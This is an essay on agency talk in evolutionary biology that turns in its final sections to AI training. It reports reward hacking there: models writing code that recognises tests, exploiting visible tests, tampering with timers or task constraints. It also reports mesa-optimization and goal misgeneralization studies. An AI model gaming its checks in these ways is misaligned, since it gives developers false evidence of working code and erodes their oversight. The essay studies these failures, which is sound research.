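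Gardner was more critical. He thought the important question was whether the concept of an agent helps scientists make testable predictions, rather than whether organisms really fit the concept, as Okasha had asked. Okasha had written that treating objects as if they had attributes they lack is not generally a useful strategy in science. Gardner answered that scientists do this all the time. Biologists treat the number of rabbits in a population as a quantity that can take fractional and even imaginary values, and physicists imagine point masses and perfectly straight lines.

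His main argument concerns optimality models, in which a biologist works out the best value of a trait and compares it with what animals do. He says we can speak of a best value only if we have in mind an agent and a goal that the value would serve. This does not imply that the trait has reached that value, or even that it is an adaptation. Biologists mostly want to explain why one species or individual differs from another, and for that they need only predict how the best value will change. He adds that people solve logical problems more easily when someone restates them in terms of agents with goals.

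The point about ease is plausible, and Millikan's criticism of Dennett leaves room for it. The claim that an optimum requires an agent is weaker. The best angle for a solar panel is the one that collects the most light, and we can calculate it without attributing any desires to the panel. That standard does depend on somebody wanting the electricity. For the wasp, the standard is the number of her mated daughters, and selection depends on that number whether or not anyone wants it to be large.

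Gardner and Okasha also disagreed about Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of natural selection, which equates the increase in average fitness that selection causes directly with the genetic variation in fitness. Okasha warned that the theorem gives no firm basis for expecting selection to produce perfect adaptation over many generations. Gardner replied that this misses the point, because the theorem's value lies in identifying the agent and her aim. When relatives do not affect one another, the agent is the individual organism and she aims to maximise her fitness. When they do, she aims to maximise her inclusive fitness, according to a modified theorem. Under a further version, a social group can count as an agent, but only if selection within the group is absent or negligible.

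This is a good answer to the worry that biologists can pick any agent they like, and it explains why the planner who wanted a large population was the wrong agent for explaining sex ratios. But Gardner's agents are organisms, groups and genes, not selection itself. His defence of agents in biology therefore supports the habit that Okasha accepts, but not the treatment of selection as an agent called Mother Nature.

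Okasha and Gardner disagreed most sharply about groups whose members are genetically identical. Biologists distinguish a herd of fast deer from a fast herd. If each deer runs fast for its own safety, the herd's speed is only a by-product. Okasha held that a non-social trait is an adaptation of the individual even when the group is a clone. Gardner replied that in a clone the best behaviour for the individual is also the best for the group, so both descriptions yield the same predictions and are equally valid. For example, we may describe a white blood cell that swallows a bacterium as maximising its own inclusive fitness or as part of the body's response to infection.

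Gardner is right about the predictions, but Sober's question about causes can still distinguish the descriptions in some cases. If a deer's speed saves it from wolves just as well when it lives alone, then the benefit to the herd played no part in making speed spread. The white blood cell is different because it leaves no lasting descendants of its own, and its work matters only through its effect on the body.

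Okasha returned to the subject in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), where he says that Darwinism forces us to reject the idea that evolution itself is directed at a goal, but that its products can still have goals. He distinguishes three ways in which biologists attribute goals. They may say that a process such as the development of an embryo tends toward a certain end, or that an animal has a goal in mind. They may also explain a trait by treating the animal as a rational agent, as when they say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. For each, he asks whether the statement is literally true and, if not, whether it is a human prejudice or a useful aid to thought. He criticises earlier writers for assuming that being goal-directed is an objective property that scientists can recognise.

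The same paper gives an example that separates an animal's goal from the reason its behaviour evolved. Some freshwater plankton swim up and down each day. The philosopher Larry Wright had pointed out that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can show by moving a lamp. Okasha adds that the behaviour probably evolved because it keeps them away from predators, which are a greater danger where there is more light. The plankton respond to the light and may be unable to detect a predator at all. In Dennett's terms, avoiding predators is a free-floating rationale. It is not the plankton's goal and, if Okasha is right about selection, it was not natural selection's goal either.

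## Can biology do without talk of agents?

Okasha accepts that biologists may treat an organism as an agent, but he objects to treating natural selection as one. The Australian philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had already made a broader objection in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He was suspicious of what he called the agential view, which describes evolution as a contest between entities with purposes and strategies, whether organisms, groups or genes. He granted that it is useful in some contexts, but thought it misleads people about how evolution fundamentally works.

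Two years later, *Biology and Philosophy* published a debate about the book. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) praised it highly, and Godfrey-Smith answered their criticisms one by one. All the reviewers admired its main idea, the Darwinian population, which is a collection of individuals that meets the three conditions for natural selection to a greater or lesser degree. This definition does not refer to agents. Sterelny gave the example of the cells in a worker ant. They divide, differ slightly and resemble the cells they came from, so they form a Darwinian population, though one with very little room to evolve.

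### The charge of paranoia

Godfrey-Smith took the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" from the biologist Richard Francis, who used it for the habit of explaining everything in evolution by "reasons, plots, and strategies".

Godfrey-Smith explained the habit psychologically. People spend their lives working out what other people want, so they think more sharply about agents and their agendas than about abstract causes. A biologist who asks what a gene is up to can use these skills, which is why David Haig recommended the practice as "a way for us to be smart" about evolution. Godfrey-Smith thought the same skills make the practice hard to stop. In a passage quoted by Veit, he wrote that someone who has once understood a phenomenon through a grand rationale becomes reluctant to settle for less, and looks for another agenda if the first doesn't fit. Gould and Lewontin had complained of the same behaviour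 in adaptationists, and Godfrey-Smith added a reason why clever people might fall into it.

Dennett took this as an attack on adaptationism in general, and Godfrey-Smith admitted that the book had not been clear enough about its target. He objected only to the idea that evolution itself is a contest between underlying agents that persist while bodies come and go, and accepted selection, adaptation and optimality. On his view, a biologist may say that eyes are adaptations for seeing, or calculate the best share of sons for a wasp. He also described a way of reasoning that he thought free of paranoia, in which a biologist imagines a population, adds a mutation and works out what happens to it, as Hamilton did in his calculation for wasps.

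### Dennett asks for bad examples

Godfrey-Smith called the agential view an uneasy mix of the metaphorical and the literal. Dennett agreed about the mix but called it "a feature, not a bug". Species shade into one another, and Godfrey-Smith himself treated reproduction and inheritance as matters of degree. Dennett therefore saw no reason to demand a sharp line between real agents and things biologists only treat as agents.

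He was right that biology can manage without such a line. But things can differ greatly in degree even with no sharp division between them. If agency comes in degrees, anyone who calls natural selection an agent has to say how much agency it has, and given the limits that Sober and Okasha identified, it has far less than a wasp.

Dennett's main complaint was that Godfrey-Smith had not shown that talk of agents does any harm. He had expected "a parade of Bad Examples", cases where such talk had misled biologists or hidden a simpler truth, and found none in the book. He pointed out that biologists talk this way in every part of their subject, from the origin of life to cell biology. Dennett thought a biologist studying the arms race between transposons, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, and the genetic elements that combat them would be incredulous to be told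 she had Darwinian paranoia. He granted that she could do the work without treating genes as beneficiaries, but compared this to theorising "with both hands tied behind one's back".

Godfrey-Smith had written that intuitions about purpose steered people wrong for centuries. Dennett replied that people were wrong about a Designer, but that William Harvey was right about what the heart is for, and naturalists were right about why males fight over mates. His reply is true, but it supports only talk of functions, which Godfrey-Smith was not attacking and which Millikan keeps after giving up the idea that Nature has beliefs.

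Finally, Dennett caught Godfrey-Smith using the language he disapproved of. He picked out phrases from the book, including the following four:

- Events at a higher level have "curtailed, constrained, or suppressed" the evolution of the parts.
- A group of cells has a way of "dealing with this problem".
- One member of a group may "prevent" others from reproducing.
- A new kind of individual needs "the alignment of reproductive interests".

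Godfrey-Smith granted the second and the fourth in a footnote to his reply, but he thought the other two were ordinary descriptions of causes. This seems fair, since a wall can constrain a river and a drought can prevent a harvest.

The two slips do not help decide the dispute. Dennett expects even a critic to use such language because it is so useful, while Godfrey-Smith expects it because the habit is so hard to break. Biologists' frequent talk of agents is therefore evidence for both explanations.

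### Judging a habit and judging a theory

Godfrey-Smith distinguished two ways to defend the agential view, which call for different evidence. One is to say only that the method has worked so far and that biologists should keep using it. No argument of principle can refute this. The only way to test it is to count the good and bad results of research guided by the method and compare them with the results of other methods. Godfrey-Smith admitted that his book contained no such count, and Dennett's review did not contain one either.

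Another reviewer in Dennett and colleagues, the American biologist David Queller, defended strategic thinking with an example that at first seems to count against it. In places with malaria, many people carry one copy of the gene variant that causes sickle cell disease. One copy protects them from malaria, but two make them ill, and people with no copy lack that protection. Someone who asked only which body is best would say that everyone should have one sickle cell copy and one normal copy. But when two such people have children, on average only half of the children have the same combination.

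Queller thought that the reasoning works if we take the gene as the agent and treat its partner gene as its environment. Suppose that people with one copy of each variant leave 10 children for every 9 left by people with two ordinary copies and every 2 left by people with two sickle copies. If q is the share of sickle copies among all copies, and people mate at random, then

average for a sickle copy = 10(1 − q) + 2q = 10 − 8q

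average for an ordinary copy = 9(1 − q) + 10q = 9 + q.

The two are equal when q is 1/9, and one child in 81 is then born with two sickle copies. The sickle variant spreads when its share is below 1/9 and declines when its share is above it.

Queller rightly argued that a biologist who did not know how the two variants affect the body would get the case wrong by any method, including a full model of the population's genetics. But a biologist who does know can find the answer from the two averages, whether or not she imagines a gene asking how it will fare with each partner. His better point was that biologists can often work out the best form of a trait without knowing the genes behind it. That is an advantage of optimality reasoning, which Godfrey-Smith had not criticized.

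The other defence is a claim about what evolution is. Dennett had said that the question "Cui bono?", or who benefits, is central to all evolutionary thinking. A single case may be enough to refute such a claim.

Godfrey-Smith's objection to the agential view starts from the reason agentialists settled on genes. A goal that takes thousands of generations to reach needs a pursuer that lasts that long. Organisms die, so Dawkins treated genes as the agents, because they last in the form of copies. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the agential view needs something that persists, but concluded that it therefore cannot cover every case, because evolution can take place in a population in which every individual is unique.

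The argument also depends on what a gene is. Dennett thought that a gene consists of information, like a poem, which is the same poem in every printed copy. He imagined that a laboratory reads the DNA of a couple, Herb and Alice. A computer shuffles and combines the two sequences as sperm and egg would, and a machine builds new DNA from the result and puts it into an egg. Dennett argued that their son Hal is surely their offspring, so what parents pass on must be information. Godfrey-Smith agreed that Hal is their offspring, but replied that somebody could also take computer images of the couple's faces, blend them and build a robot with the blended face, and this would not show that faces are made of information. For him a gene is a particular strand of DNA, and its copy is another strand that resembles it.

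This matters because of how agentialists explain altruism. If a gene makes me help my brother, who has a copy of it, then on Dennett's view the gene is a single thing that has helped itself. On Godfrey-Smith's view one strand of DNA has caused a benefit to a similar strand, and there is a selfish beneficiary only if we decide to count the two strands as one thing.

### Helpers who never help their own kind

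Godfrey-Smith's example against the foundational claim does not depend on how we count copies. It comes from Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), who give a general account of how altruism evolves.

Imagine organisms that reproduce without sex and have one copy of each gene. At one place in the genome they have either A or a, and at another either B or b. An organism with A makes a chemical that benefits its neighbour. An organism with B makes the same chemical by a different pathway. The two pathways interfere so badly that an organism with both A and B dies. The surviving types are therefore Ab and aB, which help their neighbours, and ab, which does not.

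Now suppose that Ab organisms always live next to aB organisms, and that ab organisms live next to one another. Godfrey-Smith gave no numbers, but we can use those of the helping game, where help gives the neighbour 3 and takes 1 from the helper.

| Type | Neighbour | Receives | Pays | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ab | aB | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| aB | Ab | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| ab | ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If every organism also has one offspring regardless, the helpers have three each and the rest have one. A population that starts with 10 Ab, 10 aB and 80 ab then has 30, 30 and 80 in the next generation, so the helpers' share rises from 20 per cent to 43 per cent. A generation later it is 69 per cent.

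Helping spreads even though carriers of A never help each other, and neither do carriers of B. Someone who believed that altruism survives only when some underlying entity benefits from the help it causes would find no such entity and would wrongly predict that the helpers die out.

Hamilton's rule gives the right answer if r measures the right thing. In the helping game, r was the difference between a helper's chance of meeting a helper and a non-helper's chance. Here those chances are 1 and 0, so rb − c is 2 and helping spreads. But a biologist might instead take r to be the difference between an A carrier's chance of meeting another A carrier and a non-carrier's chance of meeting one. In the starting population those chances are 0 and 10 out of 90, so r is about −0.11 and the rule predicts that A will disappear.

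*Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* quotes Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, which summed up the causes of altruism as "a tendency for like to accompany like". In this example the neighbours behave alike, but different genes cause their behaviour.

An obvious response is that Ab and aB are doing each other favours. Biologists have known since Robert Trivers's work in the 1970s that animals can gain by helping those who help them, and many regard this reciprocal altruism as part of the agential view. Godfrey-Smith answered that reciprocity is part of ordinary reasoning about selection and requires no hidden agent.

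A tit-for-tat player stops helping a partner that does not help back. An Ab organism next to an ab loses 1 in every round and gets nothing, because it makes its chemical whatever its neighbour does. So Ab organisms do not return favours, and they receive help because of where they live. The example is reciprocity only in the loose sense that benefits flow both ways.

Even genuine reciprocity would not require us to talk of agents. In the repeated game, we found when tit-for-tat spreads by comparing 20p − (1 − p) with 3p, and neither expression includes a beneficiary that persists. Fletcher and Doebeli treat these cases in the same way. They separate what an organism gets from its own act from what it gets from the acts of others. Suppose that four neighbours share whatever each produces, and that a helper uses up 3 units to produce 8. Its own act returns 2 units to it, so it loses 1. Each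 other helper in the group gives it 2 more. Helping therefore spreads if helpers have, on average, over 0.5 more helpers among their neighbours than non-helpers do. The result is the same whether the extra helpers are there because they are relatives, because they return favours or for some other reason.

Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness?*, objects that this approach implicitly introduces a new concept of altruism, since it counts reciprocal altruism as real altruism. An agentialist could build on this and say that Ab is not an altruist, because it gets back more than it gives. His claim would then cover only organisms whose help is not returned, such as the ants that shut themselves out of the nest. The claim is true of these organisms, because a gene that makes its bearers sacrifice fitness without return can spread only if other bearers gain. But this follows from the arithmetic,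 and calling the gene a selfish beneficiary only repeats that its bearers do well on average. Godfrey-Smith made the same point about calling A and B selfish beneficiaries.

Although the example is imaginary and assumes the sorting of neighbours without explaining it, it shows that altruism can evolve without the kind of agent that the foundational claim requires. It does not show that such cases are common, or that biologists would do better to stop asking who benefits.

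### Could Mother Nature be wrong?

Dennett's Mother Nature differs from a selfish gene because she stands for the whole process of selection. Millikan had argued that biologists never need to mention her beliefs. The philosopher von Bülow explains why by asking what it would mean for one of her beliefs to be false.

If animals with good eyesight live longer and leave more young, we might say that Mother Nature believes that good eyesight helps survival. She can express this belief only by letting those animals do better, so she would hold a false belief only if animals with poor eyesight did better by luck, perhaps because lightning kept striking the others. This could happen among a handful of animals, but it is almost impossible among thousands over many generations. If it did seem to happen, biologists would look for a hidden drawback of good eyesight rather than conclude that she had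 made a mistake. Von Bülow jokes that they might ask whether it attracts lightning. A belief that is always true adds nothing to the explanation beyond the fact it is about, so we can leave out the belief and mention the fact.

Birds that have settled on an island without predators may go on performing the broken-wing display because they inherited it and variants without it take time to arise and spread. A defender of Dennett could suggest that Mother Nature still believes there are predators, but selection has already changed. If the display wastes energy, birds that perform it less now leave more young.

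Von Bülow then asks whether we could drop the beliefs, keep the desires, and treat selection from the design stance as a machine for making adaptations. He thinks this also assumes too much. Someone who digs up a hammer head can infer the shape of the missing handle from the hole, because the parts were meant to fit. We can't infer one part of natural selection from another in this way. Selection would also be a poorly designed machine, since it is slow, tests every bad variant on living animals, and cannot go through a temporary loss to reach a later gain. Nor does regularly producing adaptations make that its function, because by that standard everything would have a function.

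He proposes a simpler framework, the selection stance. We suppose some process persistently favours items with more of a certain quality, and we predict those items will be common in the long run. In natural selection, the items are organisms or gene variants, and the quality is reproductive success. The stance also fits the immune system, which multiplies the antibodies that respond best to an infection, and learning by reward, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent.

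The selection stance assumes that natural selection makes progress, which fails in some of the cases described earlier. Among side-blotched lizards, for example, we can't expect any one throat colour to win. The stance is more reliable when an animal's success does not depend on what the others do.

It also does not show which traits help an animal to reproduce, as von Bülow concedes. We need the intentional stance to see why trailing a wing protects a bird's chicks, because the display depends on what a fox wants and believes. But we take that stance toward the fox, not toward Mother Nature. Von Bülow calls his own arguments "persuasive, not compelling", but taking the stance only toward the fox removes Dennett's best reason for applying it to selection, which was that we would otherwise miss the pattern.

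### The useful cheats

Ten years later, Veit supplied the bad examples that Dennett had asked for. He defined agential thinking as treating something as making a choice to achieve a goal, and gave evidence that people do this far too readily. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and viewers described the shapes as having intentions. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano makes the same point in his lectures by talking to Kevin, an orangutan puppet. The audience knows that Kevin is a puppet but still feels that he is aware of them. Veit concluded that an explanation in terms of agents can seem better than it is.

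His main case concerns the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which normally floats as separate cells in a beaker of broth. Mutants soon arise that make a glue, so their daughter cells stick together and form a mat across the surface, where there is plenty of oxygen. Other mutants then arise inside the mat that make no glue but still get the oxygen. Biologists call these mutants cheats. They multiply faster than the glue-makers until the mat falls apart.

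In 2010 the biologists Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that cheats might also save the mat. Cells without glue can leave, so they could act like seeds and found new mats elsewhere. Rainey and other colleagues tested the idea in an experiment that began with 140 beakers. Groups whose life cycle included cheats evolved higher fitness than groups from which the researchers removed them. Veit argues that the idea is so simple that somebody should have thought of it sooner, and that the word "cheat" got in the way because people assume a cheat is a problem to solve.

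He takes a second case from the biologist Corina Tarnita. When food runs out, the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* gathers into bodies in which only some cells survive as spores. One strain cannot make spores by itself and survives only by joining others. In the laboratory, this strain caused cooperation to collapse. One of its descendants then mutated into a new type, which had not simply repaired the old defect, and this type could make spores alone and outcompeted the rest. Tarnita recommends the terms "producers" and "non-producers", which leave open whether the non-producers are harmful.

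Dennett wanted examples like these, but they are weaker than Veit suggests. Rainey and Kerr called their article "Cheats as first propagules", so they had the new idea while still using the old word. Veit asks whether the mistake was thinking about agents or only describing these agents badly, since someone who thinks in terms of agents could call the same cells emigrants. Nobody knows how much sooner biologists would have had the idea with neutral words. The two cases show that a loaded word can hide a possibility, but not that talk of agents hides possibilities more often than it reveals them.

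Veit concludes that agential thinking is "neither indispensable nor always a good trick", disagreeing with Dennett, who had called the intentional stance "an indispensable Good Trick". Veit argues that where such thinking works, biologists have usually already worked out what selection is acting on, so talk of agents only summarizes what they know. The research on wasps supports this, since Fisher and Hamilton had to count descendants before anyone could say what a wasp mother should want. Braitenberg's guess about the symmetry detector does not fit this pattern, because he asked what the detector was for before anyone had worked out the answer. Veit accepts that such questions can produce hypotheses, and he does not expect biologists to give up the language.

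### Foxes, hares and viruses

More recently, some biologists and philosophers have come to hold that every organism, even one without a nervous system, has a capacity for self-determined, goal-directed activity. Some add that neither the workings of the body nor natural selection can explain this capacity. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, reject the idea as theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. They ask what the concept of agency explains that biologists could not explain without it. In simple organisms, they argue, being goal-directed is just being adapted. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that DiFrisco still thinks agency is a psychological concept and that applying it to all of life hints at a hidden self-awareness.

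The British science writer Philip Ball answered them in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*. He agrees that agency arises from molecules, bodies and evolution, but denies that this makes the concept useless. We can describe melting ice as heat breaking the bonds between water molecules without concluding that melting does not exist. Ball also argues that natural selection does not replace an account of what an animal is doing now. Knowing that foxes have evolved to chase hares, we can expect a fox to chase a hare. But we cannot say which way the hare will turn, or whether a particular fox will chase it, since the fox may be tending its young or may not be hungry enough to make the effort. To explain these things we need to know how each animal weighs its situation, and Ball thinks a theory of agency should study this in general.

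His argument works well for foxes but less well for the example that DiFrisco and Gawne had chosen, a virus that Ball describes as pursuing the bacteria it infects. Such viruses cannot swim, and they reach a bacterium by drifting into it. Calling this "pursuit" attributes a goal to what is largely an accident, although the virus does have machinery for attaching itself once it arrives.

Ball grants one of DiFrisco and Gawne's points, which matters more for Mother Nature than for any animal. They say that a goal explains something only if we can link it to a feature of the system other than the results of its behaviour. Otherwise we infer the goal from the results and then use it to explain them. The fox passes this test because the brain circuits that control the chase are there whether or not it catches the hare. Natural selection has nothing like those circuits. We learn what it "wants"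 only from what spreads, or by predicting from rates of reproduction what will spread. Ball himself describes evolution as "a process without apparent purpose or agency" that produces creatures with both.

### Three senses of "dispensable"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "dispensable", which people in these debates use for different things.

Nobody in the debate denies that biologists could in principle state every fact about evolution without talk of agents. Dennett conceded this in 1988, and according to Veit, Gardner, who defends such talk, accepts that population genetics could in principle replace it entirely. Godfrey-Smith's account of Darwinian populations shows what a description without agents looks like. The concession settles little by itself, since one could also in principle predict a chess computer's moves from the physics of its parts.

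It is unclear whether, in practice, biologists would work as well without talk of agents. Dennett showed that they use it everywhere, and Veit showed how it might mislead them, but neither compared it with the alternative. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) find that explanations that mention goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones, take less computation, and help researchers form hypotheses, but may also leave things out. Researchers could test whether the benefits are worth the risk by giving biologists the same evolutionary problems in two versions, one about cheats and strategies and one about producers and rates, and comparing how quickly they find the answers and which possibilities they overlook. Until somebody does this, Dennett can reasonably say that nobody has shown the practice to be harmful, and Godfrey-Smith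 that nobody has shown it to be necessary.

Even if biologists could avoid talk of agents, it might explain something that other descriptions do not. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, the philosopher Fermín Fulda says that a scientific account of organisms as agents must show that their agency is indispensable to explanation, and where it fits among the causes of things. Ball has a fairly good case that animals such as foxes meet the first requirement. For natural selection, Dennett's critics have the better case. The spread of Ab and aB can be explained without a beneficiary, and von Bülow found no explanation to which Mother Nature's beliefs contributed anything.

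The broken-wing display shows what biology would lose without talk of agents. We can explain the display by saying that the fox wants to eat the bird and mistakes its trailing wing for an injury, and that birds that drew foxes away this way raised more chicks. We need the fox's desire and its mistake to understand why the display works, but adding that Mother Nature wanted the chicks to live doesn't help us understand it any better.

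## Does a training process have goals?

People who build AI systems talk about training much as biologists talk about evolution, saying that it "wants" a high score or "tries" to make a model helpful. Long before modern AI, Dennett (1974) compared learning with evolution in a discussion of the law of effect, the psychologists' principle that animals come to repeat whatever brings a reward. An animal starts with many more or less arbitrary pairings of stimulus and response. Rewards make some of them more likely to recur, and the rest die out "by failing to reproduce". Dennett called the analogy with natural selection "very strong". Fodor accepted it too, and thought that his own argument against natural selection counted equally against learning by reward.

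That argument might not apply to the training of an AI model because, unlike in evolution, developers write down what they will reward and choose it for a reason.

### What happens in one training step

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In each training step, the network produces an output, a program scores it, and an algorithm changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. That direction is called the gradient. Developers repeat the step many times.

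Sometimes the right answer is already known. A language model learning to predict text gives a probability to every possible next word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. If that word was "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. The update raises that probability a little, and at 0.5 the loss would be 0.69.

In reinforcement learning the model tries something and a program rewards the result. Suppose that a model can either solve a programming problem honestly or cheat, by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Let p be the chance that it cheats. Cheating always earns a reward of 1, and honest attempts earn s on average, because some of them fail. In the simplest version of a common method, called policy gradient, one parameter controls the choice, and the average push on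 it toward cheating is proportional to

p(1 − p)(1 − s).

The last bracket is the advantage of cheating over honest work. The factor p(1 − p) appears because the algorithm can only reinforce what the model does. If the model never cheats, p is zero and training doesn't push it toward cheating, however much reward cheating would earn. If s is 0.6, the push is about 0.004 when the model cheats once in a hundred attempts and 0.1 when it cheats half the time.

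The same factor appears in the opening calculation for fast and slow runners, where the share of fast runners grows in each generation by p(1 − p) times the difference in offspring, divided by the average number of offspring. In both processes, a variant that never occurs cannot spread, which is what Dennett meant when he said that selection "can only filter".

Evolution needs a population, but a training run usually has one model. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes a population of patterns among the network's random initial parameters, with gradient descent as a selective force that strengthens the patterns that reduce the error. But these patterns leave no offspring. The range of responses that a model might give is a closer match to a population, and Dennett likewise treated an animal's possible responses as a population.

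Updates also tend to change the parameters in ways that reduce error, whereas mutations arise whether or not they would help. When a language model learns to predict text, the update raises the probability of the right word even if the model would almost never have produced it. However, the gradient describes only the slope at the current parameter values, so it gives no information about whether much better values lie beyond worse ones.

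The foresight in training comes from the developers. They can imagine a situation that has not come up and add it to the training data, or stop a run that is going badly. They can also train several versions of a model and keep the best, so they act as breeders, like Fodor's Granny, as well as writing the score.

### Three possible owners of a goal

A sentence such as "training made it want high scores" conflates the developers, the training process and the trained model. The developers are people with beliefs and desires, who may want code that works and may wrongly think that their tests measure this. The training process is the cycle of output, score and update. The trained model is the resulting network, and in many systems its parameters stop changing when training ends.

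*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) made the difference between the training process and the model central to discussions of AI safety. It notes that every AI system is "optimized for something", in the sense that it has a purpose, but may not itself optimize for anything. For example, training shapes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier does not search for ways to do so. The paper calls the learning algorithm the base optimizer and any trained network that runs a search of its own a mesa-optimizer, and it examines what such a network's objective would be.

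The paper used evolution as its model. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but it produced creatures that plan how to get food, company and much else, and often plan not to have children. The sleeper's robot could likewise abandon the purpose its maker gave it.

The comparison shows that a process can favour one thing and produce an agent that pursues another. But humans are only one example, and most products of evolution do not plan at all, so the comparison does not show that this is likely in any particular AI system.

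### Is the reward a text?

Dennett argued that when we ask what Mother Nature had in mind, there is no text to interpret. Training does have a text, because the rule for giving rewards is written in code that anyone with access can read. Developers can also keep every output, every score and intermediate copies of the model. They need not face the difficulty Millikan described with the stegosaurus, whose plates evolved for reasons that the fossils may not preserve.

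The developers wrote this text, but the algorithm receives only a number. If the developers renamed the variable "reward" to "penalty" and left the arithmetic unchanged, the run would go as before. The text is therefore good evidence of what the developers were aiming at, though it may not capture what they wanted. It determines how many points each output earned, but not which of the model's habits the points favoured.

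### The coin at the end of the level

An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a correct and clear reward can leave open what training selected for. It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a program generates new levels. The player starts on the left and tries to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any.

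During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. An agent that looked for the coin would have earned the same points as one that just went right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end. They called this goal misgeneralization because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but its apparent goal was the wrong one.

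This can be hard to see from the raw success rate, because an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it got a randomly placed coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may be due to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and reports that it went straight past coins.

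Langosco and colleagues found that the problem became much smaller when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. This adds only a slight pressure to seek the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin hits it by accident in 55 per cent of those levels, and never turns back, it averages 9.91 points a level, while a perfect coin-seeker averages 10. Without the 2 per cent, both average 10, as in the pond without pellets, except that here developers can add the pellets. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found another fix. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the trained agent could find it anywhere in the level.

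Sober's test helps to separate the readings. If we move the coin but not the wall, the agent earns points only when it touches the coin, so touching the coin was what earned them. But training changes habits, and the habit of going right also caused the agent to earn points, by leading it to the coin. "Selected for getting the coin" and "selected for going right" therefore describe two links in one causal chain, as food and small dark specks do for the frog. Neither means that training favoured looking for the coin wherever it might be, since no level rewarded that more than running right.

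In another of the experiments, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The written reward and the whole training record fit "yellow thing" as well as they fit "diagonal line", so nothing in the history made one of them the goal that training selected for. But the agent had a definite preference, which must have arisen because colour was easier than shape for the network and learning algorithm to use. So even if Dennett is right that a function can be indeterminate, the behaviour of the thing with that function need not be, and we can find out how it behaves by testing it.

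The proxy does not have to match the reward perfectly. In a third game, the agent earned points only by opening chests, and needed a key for each. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the on-screen pictures of the keys it was already carrying.

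### When the score is at fault

In CoinRun the reward was right, but the agent scored badly when the levels changed. In reward hacking the model scores well without doing what the developers intended, as when it writes code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Tests that pass such code are like the coin detector in Dennett's vending machine when it accepts a slug. The pass is an error only relative to what the developers wanted the tests for, and nothing in the training process marks it as one.

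METR, which evaluates AI models, reported such cases in 2025. Some leading models had exploited visible tests, reused cached answers or interfered with the timer that measured their performance. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks to complete with software tools and counted how often they exploited the scoring. The rate ranged from 0 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints, especially in the harder versions.

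DeepSeek-V3, which belongs to the same family as R1-Zero but did not go through the same reinforcement learning, cheated at a rate of only 0.6 per cent. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning causes the cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the evidence, treats the comparison as suggestive and warns against pooling rates from different studies, since they differ in what counts as an exploit and in how easily a model can see the scoring code. It also asks researchers to report absolute rates along with any multiplier. A reader told only that one model cheats "twenty-three times as often" would not know that the lower rate is 0.6 per cent.

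Comparing models from different companies is even less informative. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that the companies keep their training methods secret, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of rewards alone. Its researchers therefore trained smaller, publicly available models in simple artificial environments, where they could watch learning from start to finish.

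*Countdown-Code* (2026) also followed models through training, and measured the true reward for doing the task separately from the reward that the models could get by cheating. Cheating began when the true reward stopped rising in two models, and when it fell in two others. This pattern fits both a chooser who wants points, and switches to cheating once honest effort stops raising its score, and the formula for the coding model. Under the formula, cheating has an advantage as long as honest attempts sometimes fail, and its share grows slowly until it is common enough for the algorithm to reinforce it often. Where the true reward fell, cheating may have caused the drop, since a model that cheats more often solves fewer problems.

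Models that learned to cheat in *Countdown-Code* also cheated on two other sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder set. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the difficulty of cheating successfully on those problems.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied what a model learns before it starts to cheat regularly. It measured how well models judge whether their own answers are correct, whether they recognise what the tests actually reward, and whether they reason about exploiting the difference between the two. In training on code with exploitable tests, these abilities appeared before sustained cheating and predicted when it would begin and how bad it would become. They could also be detected in the network's internal activity before the model gave its answer. Across saved copies of the models, the measurements rose and fell with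 misbehaviour on unrelated tasks, but the paper does not claim that one caused the other. It also covers only programming tasks whose loopholes were known in advance.

### Is reward what a trained model wants?

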